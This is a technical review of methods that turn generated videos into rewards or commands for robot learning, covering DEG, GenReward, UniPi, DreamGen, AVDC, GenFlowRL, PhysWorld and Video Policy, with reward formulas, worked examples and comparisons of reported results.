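DEG does use that knowledge, since it fine-tunes Wan2.1, and it generates a new guidance video for each episode. With the published settings, each video has 250 frames from one camera. These show the movement in much more detail than eight frames would, but neighbouring frames may differ only by a slight shift of the gripper. The encoder has to detect such shifts while ignoring the blur and distortion in generated video.

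The natural candidate was an existing encoder, pretrained on a huge and varied set of images. Liu and colleagues examined DINOv3, a leading encoder of this kind, and found two faults. It was highly sensitive to noise, so it failed to match a blurred generated frame with a clean camera image of the same moment. It also gave very similar scores to frames that showed different moments. A gripper moving two centimetres across the same table is a tiny change compared with the differences among DINOv3's training images.

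If every pair of frames in the drawer task had a similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, almost any movement would pass a threshold of 0.85, and the reward would hardly depend on what the arm did. A designer could raise the threshold to 0.97, but errors in the generated frames might then matter as much as the gripper's position.

DEG instead trains its own small encoder on the expert videos by *contrastive learning*. It takes a batch of frames and makes two copies of each, shifting each copy by a few pixels at random. The encoder has to recognise which copies come from the same frame. For frame i, the loss is

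Lᵢ = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ is a learned score for how well one copy of frame i matches the other copy of frame j. In a batch of four, an encoder that gives every pair the same score has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If it gives the true partner a score of 5 and the three others 2, the loss falls to 0.14. The other frames in the batch come from the same few videos, so the encoder can't succeed by recognising a table or an arm. It has to encode where the gripper and the drawer are.

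Liu and colleagues compared the two encoders on a generated and a real video of the same drawer-opening movement. They took real frames at intervals of 1, 3 and 5 and plotted the similarity of each to the generated frames. DINOv3's plots looked much the same at all three intervals. With the contrastive encoder, similarity was high for frames showing the same moment and fell as the moments got further apart, so the scores gave some indication of how far apart two frames were in the task.

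The comparison consists of plots for one task, with no agents trained on each encoder, so it shows why DINOv3 looked unsuitable but not how much worse an agent would have done with it. It is also a little surprising that the contrastive encoder works on generated video, because its training adds only small shifts to real frames, and generated frames have other defects, such as blur. Perhaps an encoder that mainly represents positions is less sensitive to texture.

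### DEG's coarse and fine rewards

DEG pays the agent for following the clip roughly and in order, and separately for matching it closely. Let S(t, i) be the cosine similarity between the agent's image at step t and frame i of the guidance video. The *coarse reward* is the gain in similarity to a target frame I:

r_coarse = S(t, I) − S(t − 1, I)

The target is frame 1 at the start of the episode. When the similarity passes a threshold, 0.85 by default, the target moves four frames ahead.

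For the *fine reward*, DEG searches the whole clip for the frame i* that most resembles the agent's image:

r_fine = i* if S(t, i*) > 0.98 and i* is later than every frame matched so far, otherwise 0

The total is 100 · r_coarse + r_fine. The table works through some moments of an episode with these default settings and invented similarities.

| What the arm does | Similarity | Payment | Consequence |
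|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards its position in frame 5, the current target | To frame 5: from 0.60 to 0.72 | Coarse: 100 × 0.12 = 12 | None, as 0.72 is below 0.85 |
| Gets closer | To frame 5: from 0.72 to 0.88 | Coarse: 100 × 0.16 = 16 | The target becomes frame 9 |
| Drifts away from its position in frame 9 | To frame 9: from 0.81 to 0.78 | Coarse: 100 × (−0.03) = −3 | None |
| Reaches almost exactly its position in frame 40 | To frame 40: 0.985 | Fine: 40 | Frames up to 40 no longer earn the fine reward |

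Like DiTaR's reward, the coarse reward depends on change, so an arm that stays still gets nothing. An arm that moves back and forth in front of the same target loses on the way back what it gained on the way there. TeViR instead rewards a good position again at every step. The low threshold also gives the agent some freedom to bring the gripper to a handle in a different way from the one in the guidance video.

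That tolerance is a weakness at the handle, where an image can be 85% similar to the target even though the gripper has missed. Liu and colleagues added the fine reward so that the last few millimetres would affect the agent's reward. It also helps an agent that took a different route at first. In the last row of the table, the arm has reached frame 40 while the coarse target is still frame 9. If the similarity to frame 9 falls by 0.20 as the arm moves on, the coarse reward is −20, which the fine reward of 40 more than offsets.

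The fine reward for closely matching a frame equals the frame's number, so later frames give larger rewards, and these rewards add up. An agent that closely matches frames 10, 20, 30 and 40 in turn receives 100, whereas one that matches only frame 40 receives 40. The formula thus favours following the clip closely throughout, even though the coarse reward was meant to let the agent choose its own route.

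Both rewards were necessary. After 250,000 steps on the drawer task, the agent trained with both opened the drawer. With only the coarse reward, the agent had learned the general movement but couldn't handle the drawer precisely. With only the fine reward, it could grasp the handle but showed little tendency to follow the movement in the clip.

When a success signal is available, DEG+ adds it to the reward with a default weight of 10. At that weight, one success signal adds less to the reward than a single close match with any frame after the tenth. For the assembly task, where the arm has to place a ring on a peg, Liu and colleagues raised the weight to 100.

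### GenReward: the whole attempt and one goal frame

TeViR and DEG compare one moment at a time, whereas GenReward (*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*) compares sequences. CogVideoX generates a goal video from a description of the task and a suitable image. Every 128 steps, GenReward takes 16 evenly spaced frames from the agent's history and 16 from the goal video. It passes both sets through CogVideoX's own video encoder, which compresses changes over time as well as the content of each frame. The *video-level reward* is the cosine similarity between the two encodings.

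Even spacing makes the two sequences equally long, so no marker of progress is needed here, but their pacing can still differ. If the agent spends half of its time approaching an object and the robot in the goal video spends a quarter of its time doing so, the frames in between won't line up.

A similarity for the whole sequence also gives little indication of which action to take next. GenReward therefore adds a *frame-level reward* for actions that are likely to lead to a particular goal image. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, selects the frame of the goal video that best fits the task description. DINOv3 turns this frame into a list of numbers, g. Two trained networks, F and B, then estimate how much an action a in the current state s helps to reach the goal:

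r_FB = F(s, a, g)ᵀ B(g)

This is a *forward-backward representation*. F summarises where the agent is likely to go if it takes the action and then pursues the goal, and B summarises how a state can be reached. Their product is large if the agent is likely to visit the goal state. It estimates a number of visits rather than a probability, with later visits counting for less and the total taken relative to how common the state is in the agent's stored experience.

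The networks learn from consecutive steps. The visits they predict after an action should equal those at the next step plus the discounted visits they predict from then on. An action that brings the gripper behind a drawer handle can therefore earn a high reward while the drawer is still shut, if that position has usually led to an open drawer. Comparing images can't reveal this connection. GenReward trains the networks during the first 100,000 steps and then freezes them. This keeps the reward stable, but the networks learn only from a period when the agent is still fairly incompetent.

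The networks can learn which actions lead where only if the training loss includes the state that followed each action, but the printed formula has the goal image in its place. The best solution to that formula is the same value, 1/(1 − γ), for every state and action, and a constant reward would give the agent no guidance. This may only be a notation error. Removing the action from the calculation lowered the score on a simulated walking task from 782 to 435, which suggests that the trained networks do distinguish between actions, although the lower score varied widely.

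The final reward is

r = 0.01 · r_video + 0.00001 · r_FB + r_env

where r_env is the environment's own reward. A cosine similarity is at most 1, so the video-level term adds at most 0.01 each time. Episodes last 256 steps and the method computes the term every 128 steps, so it can contribute only about 0.02 to an episode whose total reward runs into the hundreds. The frame-level term has no fixed range, so its contribution is harder to judge. Removing the video-level term nevertheless lowered performance on a pick-and-place task. It is hard to see how such a small number could matter, unless the published weights apply to rewards on some other scale.

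### Matching a video of another robot

In TeViR and DEG, the guidance video shows the agent's own robot in its own surroundings. In GenReward's main tests, the agent controls a simulated arm in Meta-World, but the goal videos are in the style of Bridge, a dataset of real-robot recordings. For the pick-and-place task, one goal video shows a robot picking up a blue fork, while the agent has a different arm and table and no fork.

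Colours, exact positions and the shape of the arm can't match in this case. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* doesn't analyse which features do match, so any explanation is an inference. One candidate is the order of events, in which an arm comes down, closes its gripper and lifts something. A video encoder could represent this sequence similarly for a real kitchen and a simulated table. However, the cosine similarity compares the two videos region by region, so a lift on the left of one picture and on the right of the other would match poorly.

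The goal frame may transfer better. DINOv3 was poor at assessing small shifts on the same table, but representing a gripper that holds an object is easier, and the representation may be much the same for a fork as for another object. The network still has to relate this goal to states from a different encoder, which the agent learns. The environment reward continues to specify which object to move and where to put it, so the video could be useful even if it conveys only that the gripper should close on something and lift it.

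The experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Goal videos in the style of RT-1's real-robot recordings and RLBench's simulated ones also improved performance on the pick-and-place task. On the walking task, which involves no change of robot arm, a randomly chosen goal frame gave a score of 663, compared with 782 for the frame CLIP selected and 640 for the environment reward alone. So the choice of frame seems to matter, but it doesn't have to be perfect. In a clip of a robot picking up an apple, CLIP ranked a frame with an incomplete grasp above one with a complete grasp, and the agent still did better than with the environment reward alone. A goal video of an unrelated task would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of the video's content from the effect of adding almost any extra reward.

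### What each method needs

| | TeViR | DEG | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert videos | 30 per task for each view | 3 to 5 per task | Videos of other robots in the main tests, none in some others |
| Camera views | Three | One | One |
| Text | A short instruction | A paragraph describing the movement | A short description |
| Guidance video | New for each episode, 8 frames | New for each episode, 250 frames | A goal video that can show another scene |
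| Settings that vary by task | Match threshold, camera weights | Both match thresholds, and for assembly also the target step and success weight | None in the published list |
| Environment reward | Optional | Optional | Always included |

Liu and colleagues say TeViR needs 60 videos, whereas Chen and colleagues report 30 for each view. DEG needs far fewer by either count, but it has to generate a long clip for every episode, which is slow. GenReward uses most of its compute at the start. Fine-tuning CogVideoX took seven days on 16 A100 processors, while TeViR's much smaller video model trained for about 20 hours on one A6000.

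The text prompt is an easily overlooked part of the supervision. TeViR's instruction for the drawer task is three words long, while DEG's prompt describes the whole detour that the handwritten reward left out, including which gripper jaw goes inside the handle. Writing DEG's prompt still required knowing how to open the drawer, but describing this in a sentence is much easier than turning it into a formula. It is unclear how much of DEG's success on this task comes from the prompt and how much from the three expert videos.

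The thresholds also vary by task. TeViR's range from 0.7 for opening a door to 0.9 for closing one. DEG's default thresholds are 0.85 and 0.98, but several door, button and coffee-machine tasks use 0.80 and 0.95, and the window and hammer tasks use 0.80 and 0.96. If a threshold is too low, the target moves on before the agent has caught up, and if it is too high, the agent gets stuck. If the researchers chose these values by looking at success rates, they relied on a success signal that the agents didn't receive in training. On a new task where success can't be measured, someone would have to choose the thresholds by eye or accept the defaults.

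GenReward doesn't need expert videos of the agent's own task, but it does need a reward from the environment. In its main tests, this was Meta-World's handwritten dense reward, which video rewards are supposed to make unnecessary. Further tests used sparser rewards, including a plain success signal. The tests therefore support using GenReward to improve an existing reward, while TeViR and DEG can also be tried where there is none.

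### Scoring the change or checking the ending

TeViR and DEG work only if they judge the agent's progress correctly. Liang and colleagues, who class TeViR with rewards that divide a task into stages, call recognizing the stage the critical step. A single image can be misleading. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that a robot may be close to the goal but stuck, or may pass through a promising position before overshooting. An image of either situation could resemble a late frame of a successful video.

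Their method scores the latest movement instead of the position. From the recent frames and the instruction, a model trained only on successful recordings predicts what the scene should look like a short time later. It makes this prediction in compressed form and doesn't produce a watchable video. The method then compares the predicted change with the change that the robot actually made:

r = a · m − 0.3 · (1 − m)

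where a is the cosine similarity of the two changes, and m is 1 if they are equally large and approaches 0 as their sizes diverge. If the robot moves in nearly the right direction (a = 0.9) but only half as far as predicted, m is 0.5 and the reward is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. A movement of the right size in the wrong direction, with a at −0.8, earns −0.8. A robot that stands still when it should be moving gets about −0.3.

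Dream2Reward makes a new prediction for every movement it scores, so it needs no target frame or record of progress. When the robot knocks an object over, the reward drops at once, and it can rise again as soon as the robot starts to correct the mistake. The method is probably weakest in unfamiliar situations, because a model trained only on successful attempts has little basis for predicting how an expert would recover from a mistake that never appeared in those attempts.

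VLMeg, from the group behind DEG, adds a success check to DEG's matching reward. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that an inaccurate dense reward can lead an agent to states that look right but aren't successful. They therefore use DEG's reward only to guide exploration, and judge success with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The method first compares the agent's images with the last part of the guidance video. If none is close enough, the episode earns no success reward and the method doesn't query the model. Otherwise, it shows the model the closest image, the first image of the episode and the last frame of the guidance video, and asks whether the task is complete. If the model says yes, the method adds a fixed reward to every step of the episode.

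On images of a faucet-closing task, the model was right every time with generated reference frames and 42% of the time without them. Its accuracy also depended on the arm's position. When the arm was close to an expert's position, the model judged all successes and failures correctly. When the arm was far from it, the model recognised 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, so it answered "no" about four times out of five whether or not the task had succeeded. These checks cover only one task. The method can also fail if the guidance video ends with the wrong result, because a genuine success may then never look similar enough to that ending to be passed to the model.

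Other recent methods base the reward on motion instead of comparing images. *Gen2Dex* (2026) and *Grounding Generated Video Plans in Simulation Towards Versatile Dexterous Controllers* (2026) recover the motion of a hand and an object from a generated video, then reward a simulated robot hand for following that motion.

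## How can an agent imitate a generated video more directly?

An agent trained with a video-matching reward has to find its own motor commands, which takes a lot of practice. But a clip of an arm opening a drawer already implies most of the commands, because the gripper has to get from its position in one frame to its position in the next. Some methods recover the commands from the clip, while others recover the drawer's motion and work out the commands from that, so the robot needs less practice or none.

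But practice also corrects mistakes. Suppose a clip shows the gripper closing two centimetres to the left of a drawer's handle. A robot that executes the recovered commands *open-loop*, without checking the camera again, will close its gripper on air and pull. Under *closed-loop* control, the robot keeps taking new images and may correct its course if its policy has learned how. An agent that learns by trial and error can abandon that grasp, as long as its reward depends on what happens to the drawer.

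### UniPi: turning frames into commands

Most of these methods build on UniPi, which Du, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). UniPi gives a video diffusion model a camera image and an instruction. The model first generates a few widely spaced frames that outline the plan, then fills in the frames between them. It receives the starting image alongside every frame it generates, which helps keep the scene consistent. A small inverse dynamics model then converts the frames into commands.

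The inverse dynamics model has to learn from recordings that include the robot's actions, but it needs relatively few, and the robot doesn't have to do anything useful in them. The command that moves a gripper one centimetre to the left is the same whether the gripper is opening a drawer or waving about. Knowledge of the task comes from the video model, which learns from video without recorded actions.

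Du and colleagues tested UniPi on a simulated arm that had to colour a white block by putting it in a bowl, then place it as instructed, such as to the left of another block. On instructions absent from its training data, UniPi succeeded in 46% of attempts, compared with 10% for the best of four alternatives. The video model had learned from 200,000 clips of a scripted arm, so the test measured how well UniPi handles new combinations of familiar elements, not whether it can learn from little data.

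UniPi could generate a new clip after every action, but to save computation, Du and colleagues ran the whole sequence of commands open-loop in all their experiments. If one frame shows the gripper in the wrong place, the robot gets a wrong command and starts the later commands from the wrong position, and it doesn't learn from the resulting failure. The inverse dynamics model doesn't catch errors in the video, because it returns a command for any pair of frames, even if the drawer has jumped open by itself between them.

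### DreamGen: generated videos as training data

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, use generated videos before the robot starts work instead of while it is working. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a video model, usually Wan2.1, on recordings of people steering the robot.
2. Give it starting images and instructions, and generate many clips.
3. Label the clips with commands. An inverse dynamics model looks at two frames and predicts the run of commands between them, then moves one step along and repeats.
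4. Train a policy to produce these commands from the camera images and the instruction.

The finished policy runs without the video model, so slow video generation doesn't delay the robot. The policy also takes in new images as it works, so it can respond if an object is slightly out of place.

Jang and colleagues had 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot, which showed it only picking things up and putting them down. The video model could nevertheless generate clips of the robot pouring, ironing or opening a laptop. They made 50 clips for each of 14 such behaviours and trained a policy only on those clips. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same kind of policy trained on the recordings. On 13 tasks in rooms that didn't appear in the recordings, the score rose from 0 to 28.5%.

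These scores include partial credit, such as half marks for picking up the bottle in the pouring task, which is why a robot that had only learned to pick things up could score at all. They ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. The inverse dynamics model was trained only on pick-and-place movements, but it could still label the new behaviours, probably because it receives no instruction and only has to infer how the arm moved.

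Real recordings remain more useful than generated ones. On four other tasks, the humanoid scored 37% after training on a tenth of the available recordings, 46% after generated clips were added, and 69% with all the recordings and no generated clips. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, a policy trained only on 240,000 generated clips succeeded in 20.6% of attempts. Generating the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 processor-minutes per clip.

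Errors in a DreamGen clip enter the training data. If a clip made for "close the lunchbox" shows the lid stopping halfway, the policy trains on it as a successful demonstration. Scattered errors may partly cancel out over 50 clips, but the policy learns any error that the video model makes every time. Jang and colleagues replayed the inferred commands in a simulated copy of the humanoid and found that most of the problems came from the videos, not from inferring the commands. Because the policy learns only by copying, its training includes no signal of whether the lunchbox closed. It could practise afterwards with such a signal, but that isn't part of the method.

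### AVDC: following the object

AVDC, which Ko, Mao and colleagues present in *Learning to Act from Actionless Videos through Dense Correspondences* (2023), needs no recordings of actions. It tracks the object's motion in the clip rather than the arm's, and leaves control of the arm to standard robot software.

A diffusion model generates eight frames from a camera image and a prompt. An existing network then computes the *optical flow* between neighbouring frames, which is the distance and direction that each pixel has moved. Adding up these movements gives a track for every visible point on the front of the drawer. Another network, or a person, marks which pixels belong to the drawer, and a depth measurement of the starting image gives the points' positions in space, xᵢ. AVDC then looks for the movement Tₜ, a rotation combined with a shift, that best explains the tracks up to frame t. It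 minimises

Σᵢ ‖uᵢₜ − proj(Tₜ xᵢ)‖²

Here uᵢₜ is the position of point i in frame t according to the flow, and proj(Tₜ xᵢ) is where the camera would see that point if the drawer had moved by Tₜ. AVDC needs depth only for the first image because it assumes that the object is rigid, which is true of a drawer but not of a cloth.

The robot picks a random grasp on the object, or a contact point to push if it can't grasp it, and carries that point through the movements T₁ to T₈. If the generated drawer slides out at an angle, the robot would pull at an angle, but an extra finger on the generated arm would do no harm. *Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (2025) adds that the depth data and the object's outline may be missing or unreliable in practice. It proposes a small network that learns from a few labelled videos to convert flow into actions.

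Ko and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the video and the flow accumulate over a long plan. If the robot moves less than a millimetre over 15 steps and the task isn't finished, AVDC generates a new clip from the current image. With this limited feedback, the robot can recover when its gripper has lost its hold and stopped, but if it is moving steadily along a wrong path, it continues to the end. AVDC also needs a way to detect whether the task is finished, and a new clip may repeat the old mistake.

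### Why object motion transfers between bodies

A drawer slides out along the same line whether a human hand or a metal gripper opens it. That motion doesn't depend on skin, sleeves, cables or lighting, which make up most of the difference between a video of a person and the robot's own camera images. A method that compares images has to learn to ignore these differences.

Generated videos give another reason to follow objects rather than hands. *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hands in these videos are often hallucinated or move inconsistently, while the motion of objects is more stable. A real robot arm put a book in a bookshelf in 90% of attempts when it followed the object and in 30% when it followed the reconstructed hand. For putting a shoe in a box, the figures were 80% and 10%.

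However, the motion of the drawer doesn't show where to hold it or how hard to pull. Two bodies may need quite different grips to produce the same motion, so the grip has to come from another source. AVDC uses a random grasp, which is crude. An agent can instead learn a grip by practice, using reinforcement learning.

### GenFlowRL: object motion as a reward

*GenFlowRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for making an object move as it does in a generated plan. Its generator, adapted from AnimateDiff, the video model behind Video-TADPoLe, produces tracks of points on the object rather than pictures of the scene. The training data came from 12,000 simulated recordings of ten tasks with three different bodies, one of them a sphere that stands in for a human hand. Ko and colleagues had gotten worse results from generating optical flow directly than from generating a video first,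 perhaps because most of a flow field is empty when only one object moves. Tracks confined to the object may be easier to learn.

GenFlowRL samples 128 of the points and summarises their motion. Let pᵢₜ be the position of point i in the image at step t, and cₜ the average of all N positions. The summary consists of

shiftₜ = cₜ − c₁

turnₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢₜ − cₜ) × (pᵢ₁ − c₁)

The cross product × multiplies the lengths of two arrows by the sine of the angle between them, so the second quantity measures how far the object has rotated in the image. Averaging removes much of the random error. If each of the 128 points were off by about 8 pixels independently of the others, their average would be off by only about 0.7. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the points share, such as when the track leads to the wrong bowl. The sine is the same for turns of 30 and 150 degrees. This matters little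 in the pouring task, where the goal is a tilt of roughly 56 to 79 degrees, but it could mislead an agent that has to turn something over.

The agent's own camera supplies the same summary of the real object, and the match between the two is

match = 1 − min(difference² / C, 1)

where C is a constant that sets how much difference the reward tolerates. This is only one part of the full reward:

| Stage | Reward at each step |
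|---|---|
| Approaching the object | 0.25 × (1 − tanh(10 × distance)) |
| Gripping or touching it | 0.25 |
| Moving it | 0.25 + 0.75 × match |
| Task completed | 1 |

The match compares step t of the attempt with step t of the plan, so an agent that is slow to grip the object falls behind. The policy receives the next few steps of the planned motion as input to help the agent keep pace. The other rows of the table require the distance to the object, a test for contact and a test for success, all handwritten signals that a simulator can easily supply.

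They also let the agent correct a bad plan through practice. If the planned track stops short of the goal, an agent that happens to go further receives the full reward for completing the task. This protection is incomplete, because an agent that follows a wrong track exactly also receives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 per step, the same as one that has succeeded, and may have little reason to look for anything better.

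Yu and colleagues compared GenFlowRL with Im2Flow2Act, which generates similar tracks but learns to follow them by copying recorded actions. When tracks from real demonstrations were replaced with generated ones, Im2Flow2Act's success rate at folding a cloth fell from 90% to 35%, while GenFlowRL's fell from 95% to 80%. On a task where the arm has to tip a peg upright against a wall, Im2Flow2Act's rate fell from 60% to 45% and GenFlowRL's from 90% to 85%. This is some of the best evidence that practice makes up for faulty guidance, although GenFlowRL's handwritten rewards and averaged tracks may also have helped.

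In another test, they distorted the generated tracks. The strongest distortion, which could move the end of a track by 20 pixels or more in an image 480 pixels wide, reduced average success over five tasks from 90% to 77%. They seem to have added the distortion after training. If so, the test shows that a trained policy can cope with distorted tracks, but not that an agent can learn from them.

Yu and colleagues tested the reward on a physical arm but did not train a policy with it there. They recorded human hands doing four tasks and had the arm repeat the motions, and the reward rose steadily as it did. They also note that tracks in a flat image may not capture rotations out of the image plane, such as twisting off a lid.

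### PhysWorld: practising in a rebuilt scene

Mao and colleagues let the robot practise without a handwritten success signal and without risk to the real drawer. Their method, PhysWorld, builds a simulation of the scene from a single generated video. It needs one camera image with depth and an instruction, and proceeds as follows:

1. A video model, usually Google's Veo 3, generates a clip of the task.
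2. Software estimates the depth of every frame. The estimates have no reliable scale, so PhysWorld stretches and shifts them until the first frame agrees with the real depth measurement.
3. A generator turns the image of each object into a complete three-dimensional model, including the sides that the camera can't see. For the background, PhysWorld fills in the areas behind the objects on the assumption that the objects rest on a surface.
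4. A vision-language model guesses weights and friction from the type of object. PhysWorld then aligns the scene with gravity and lifts any object that has sunk into the table.
5. A tracker follows the position and orientation of the object through the clip. These become the targets.

The agent then learns in the simulation. It doesn't start from nothing, because a grasping program and a motion planner propose an action at each step and the policy only adds a correction:

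action = proposal + correction

This is *residual reinforcement learning*. On a task of pouring a tomato from a pan onto a plate, the agent learned within a few hundred rounds of training, while learning without proposals took longer. The main reward is

r = w₁ · exp(−k₁ · position error) + w₂ · exp(−k₂ · orientation error)

where the errors are the differences between the simulated object and its target at that moment of the clip, and the w's and k's are constants. The agent loses reward if its gripper strays from an object it should be holding, or if it asks for a movement that the arm can't make.

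Practice in a simulator should correct much of the physically implausible guidance. If the drawer in the clip starts to slide before the gripper reaches it, the simulated drawer still stays shut until something pulls it, so the agent misses some reward at first and then has to grip the handle and catch up. Practice doesn't correct off-task guidance, however. If the clip shows the wrong drawer opening, the agent gets its best reward by opening that drawer, because the reward doesn't depend on the instruction.

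PhysWorld succeeded in 82% of its attempts on a real arm, with ten attempts at each of ten tasks such as watering flowers and sweeping paper into a dustpan. RIGVid, the best of three competitors, succeeded in 67%. RIGVid also follows the object's position in a generated video, but it controls the real arm with a grasping program and a planner, without practicing in simulation first, so the comparison shows roughly what the practice adds. Failed grasps fell from 18% with RIGVid to 3% with PhysWorld. Errors in the rebuilt scene, which RIGVid doesn't need, caused 7% of PhysWorld's attempts to fail. Practice can't correct these errors, such as a wrongly guessed shape behind an object, because it takes place inside the rebuilt scene.

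The success rate also depends on whether the software can process the video. Mao and colleagues generated ten clips per task with each of four models. The object could be tracked reliably in 70% of the clips from Veo 3, 36% from Tesseract (a model trained on robot data), 4% from CogVideoX and 2% from Cosmos-2B. A trackable clip may still show the wrong thing, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of clips that give good guidance.

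### Video Policy: generating video and actions together

*Video Generators are Robot Policies* (Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Video Policy, which generates a robot's commands together with the video instead of extracting them from a finished clip. A video diffusion model removes noise from the future frames while a smaller network removes noise from a sequence of commands, using the video model's internal features at each stage. The model predicts 32 commands at a time, covering about 1.6 seconds, and in simulation the robot executes half of them before the model receives a new observation of the scene.

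The video model first learns to predict videos of the robot at work. It is then frozen while the action network learns the matching commands from human demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations per task, Video Policy succeeded in 63% of attempts on the 24 RoboCasa tasks. The GR00T N1 policy reached 50% with 300 demonstrations per task, and 58% when Jang and colleagues added their 240,000 generated clips. On Libero10, a set of ten longer household tasks, Video Policy reached 94%, while UniPi scored 0% in an earlier comparison.

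Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues conclude that success is closely tied to the generated video, and several of their results support this:

- Without fine-tuning on videos of the robot, success on RoboCasa fell from 63% to 9%.
- Training both networks together, so that the commands could also shape the video model, gave 57%, which is worse than leaving the video model alone.
- In a separate test, success was 67% when the model predicted the full 32 steps of video, 55% with 16 steps, and 30% when it only reproduced the current image.
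- When the action network saw demonstrations of only 12 tasks but the video model had seen videos of all 24, average success over the 24 was 41%. A standard policy trained on the same 12 tasks reached 21%.

These results show that learning to predict video helps the robot act, but they don't directly show that better clips lead to better attempts, because nobody compared the quality of individual clips with the outcomes. The closest evidence comes from tests of a physical robot with familiar objects in new positions. It stood an object upright in only 3 of 10 attempts and stacked cups in 3 of 10. The researchers traced these failures to unrealistic predictions, such as clips in which the object never ended up upright.

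The commands come from the same features as the video, so a wrong prediction produces a wrong movement. Taking a new observation after each batch of commands can correct a gripper that has drifted, but not a model that keeps predicting the wrong outcome. The policy learns only by copying demonstrations, so it will probably repeat the same failure. Frequent observation is also slow, since a 25-frame clip takes about 9 seconds to generate on an A100 processor and covers less than two seconds of movement.

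## How much faster do agents learn?

A robot that follows a generated video directly needs little or no practice. Turning the video into a reward is therefore worthwhile only if it makes practice much shorter, or makes it possible where the environment has no usable reward. Almost every reward described here did one or the other when researchers tested their own methods. The size of the gains is less clear, because the studies measured different things and some results reversed when other researchers ran the same methods.

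### What the studies measured

Researchers count practice in *environment steps*, each made up of one action and the camera image that follows it. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would need about 14 hours for 500,000 steps and 56 hours for 2 million, plus the time it takes someone to close the drawer after each attempt. The same steps take much less time and effort in a simulator.

The number of steps also depends on the *learner*, the algorithm that uses the rewards to improve the policy. DrQ and its successor DrQ-v2 learn from stored experience. DreamerV3 also learns to predict what will happen next and trains the policy on those predictions, so it can learn more from each real step. A fair test keeps the learner the same and changes only the reward.

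The table lists the main tests by the methods' own inventors. A plus sign marks versions that add the environment's success signal.

| Method | Tasks | Expert videos per task | Environment's own reward | Learner | Steps | Runs | Comparison and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 28: simulated bodies, Atari games, robot arms | 50 or 100 | No | DreamerV3, DrQ | — | 3 | Close to agents with the true reward, and better than them on robot arms |
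| XIPER | 11 with simulated bodies | 50, of a body that looks different | No | DreamerV3 | 10 million | 3 | Best of four video methods on most tasks |
| TeViR | 8 in Meta-World | 30 per camera view | No | DrQ-v2 | 2 million | 3 | Learned well on all 8, while three rivals failed most of them |
| DEG | 12 simulated | 3 to 5 | No | — | 500,000 | — | Better than earlier methods, including TeViR |
| Diffusion Reward | 7 in Meta-World, 3 with a robot hand | 20 or 50 | Sparse | DrQ-v2 | 3 million for the hand, varied for the rest | 5 | 38% and 35% better than the best rivals |
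| Diffusion Reward | 5 others in Meta-World | None of these tasks | Sparse | DrQ-v2 | — | 4 | Better than its rivals on all 5 |
| TeViR+ | 8 in Meta-World | 30 per camera view | Sparse | DrQ-v2 | 1 million | 3 | Faster than the sparse reward alone and than Diffusion Reward |
| TeViR+ | 2 on a physical arm | 30 per camera view | Sparse | HIL-SERL | — | — | 100% success, against 65% and 90% with the sparse reward alone |
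| DEG+ | 16 simulated | 3 to 5 | Sparse | — | — | — | About level with handwritten dense rewards on most |
| TADPoLe | 12 in Meta-World | None | Sparse | — | — | — | Worse on average than the sparse reward alone |
| GenReward | 5 in Meta-World | Videos of other robots | Dense | DreamerV3 | — | — | For example, a return of 822 against 398 with the dense reward alone |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they cover different tasks and use different measures, such as success rate after 500,000 steps and total score under a handwritten reward.

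### Learning with no reward from the environment

VIPER had the broadest test, with 15 tasks for simulated bodies, 7 Atari games and 6 robot-arm tasks. Escontrela and colleagues compared its agents with agents that received the tasks' own rewards. VIPER's agents did nearly as well on the simulated-body tasks and the Atari games. On the simulated-body tasks, they had only camera images, while the other agents received a dense reward and the exact state of the simulation. VIPER's agents did better on the robot-arm tasks, because the tasks' own rewards arrive only after a long series of correct actions.

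A video reward beats the reward it replaces only on the robot-arm tasks. On the other 22 tasks, it can be nearly as good, which is useful if there is no other reward, but agents don't learn faster than with the original reward.

VIPER also did better than Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an older way of learning from expert videos. While the agent practises, AMP trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. Escontrela and colleagues stopped AMP's runs with the simulated bodies early because the results were poor, so the comparison doesn't show whether AMP would have improved later.

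VIPER succeeded on the saucepan task even though its video model had been trained only on videos of the other arm performing it. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and the model had already been trained on other videos showing the arm and the saucepan.

XIPER's agents practised for 10 million steps, far more than those of TeViR or DEG. Yang, Zu and colleagues compared XIPER with VIPER and two adversarial methods similar to AMP. They report that XIPER did better on nine of twelve tasks, but they list only eleven, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. One of the adversarial methods trained for only 5 million steps because it had become stuck. The comparisons show that XIPER is a better way to learn from an expert that looks different, but not how much practice it saves compared with a true reward, because none of the comparison agents had one.

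Chen and colleagues tested TeViR with no environment reward on eight Meta-World tasks, comparing it with VIPER, RoboCLIP, and Diffusion Reward without its usual success signal. RoboCLIP uses a vision-language model to give a single reward at the end of an attempt, based on how well the footage fits a description of the task. Its agents failed nearly every task. On closing a window, for example, the arm approached the window but never shut it. VIPER and Diffusion Reward failed most tasks within the 2 million steps. On closing a door, the Diffusion Reward agent learned the task and then lost the ability.

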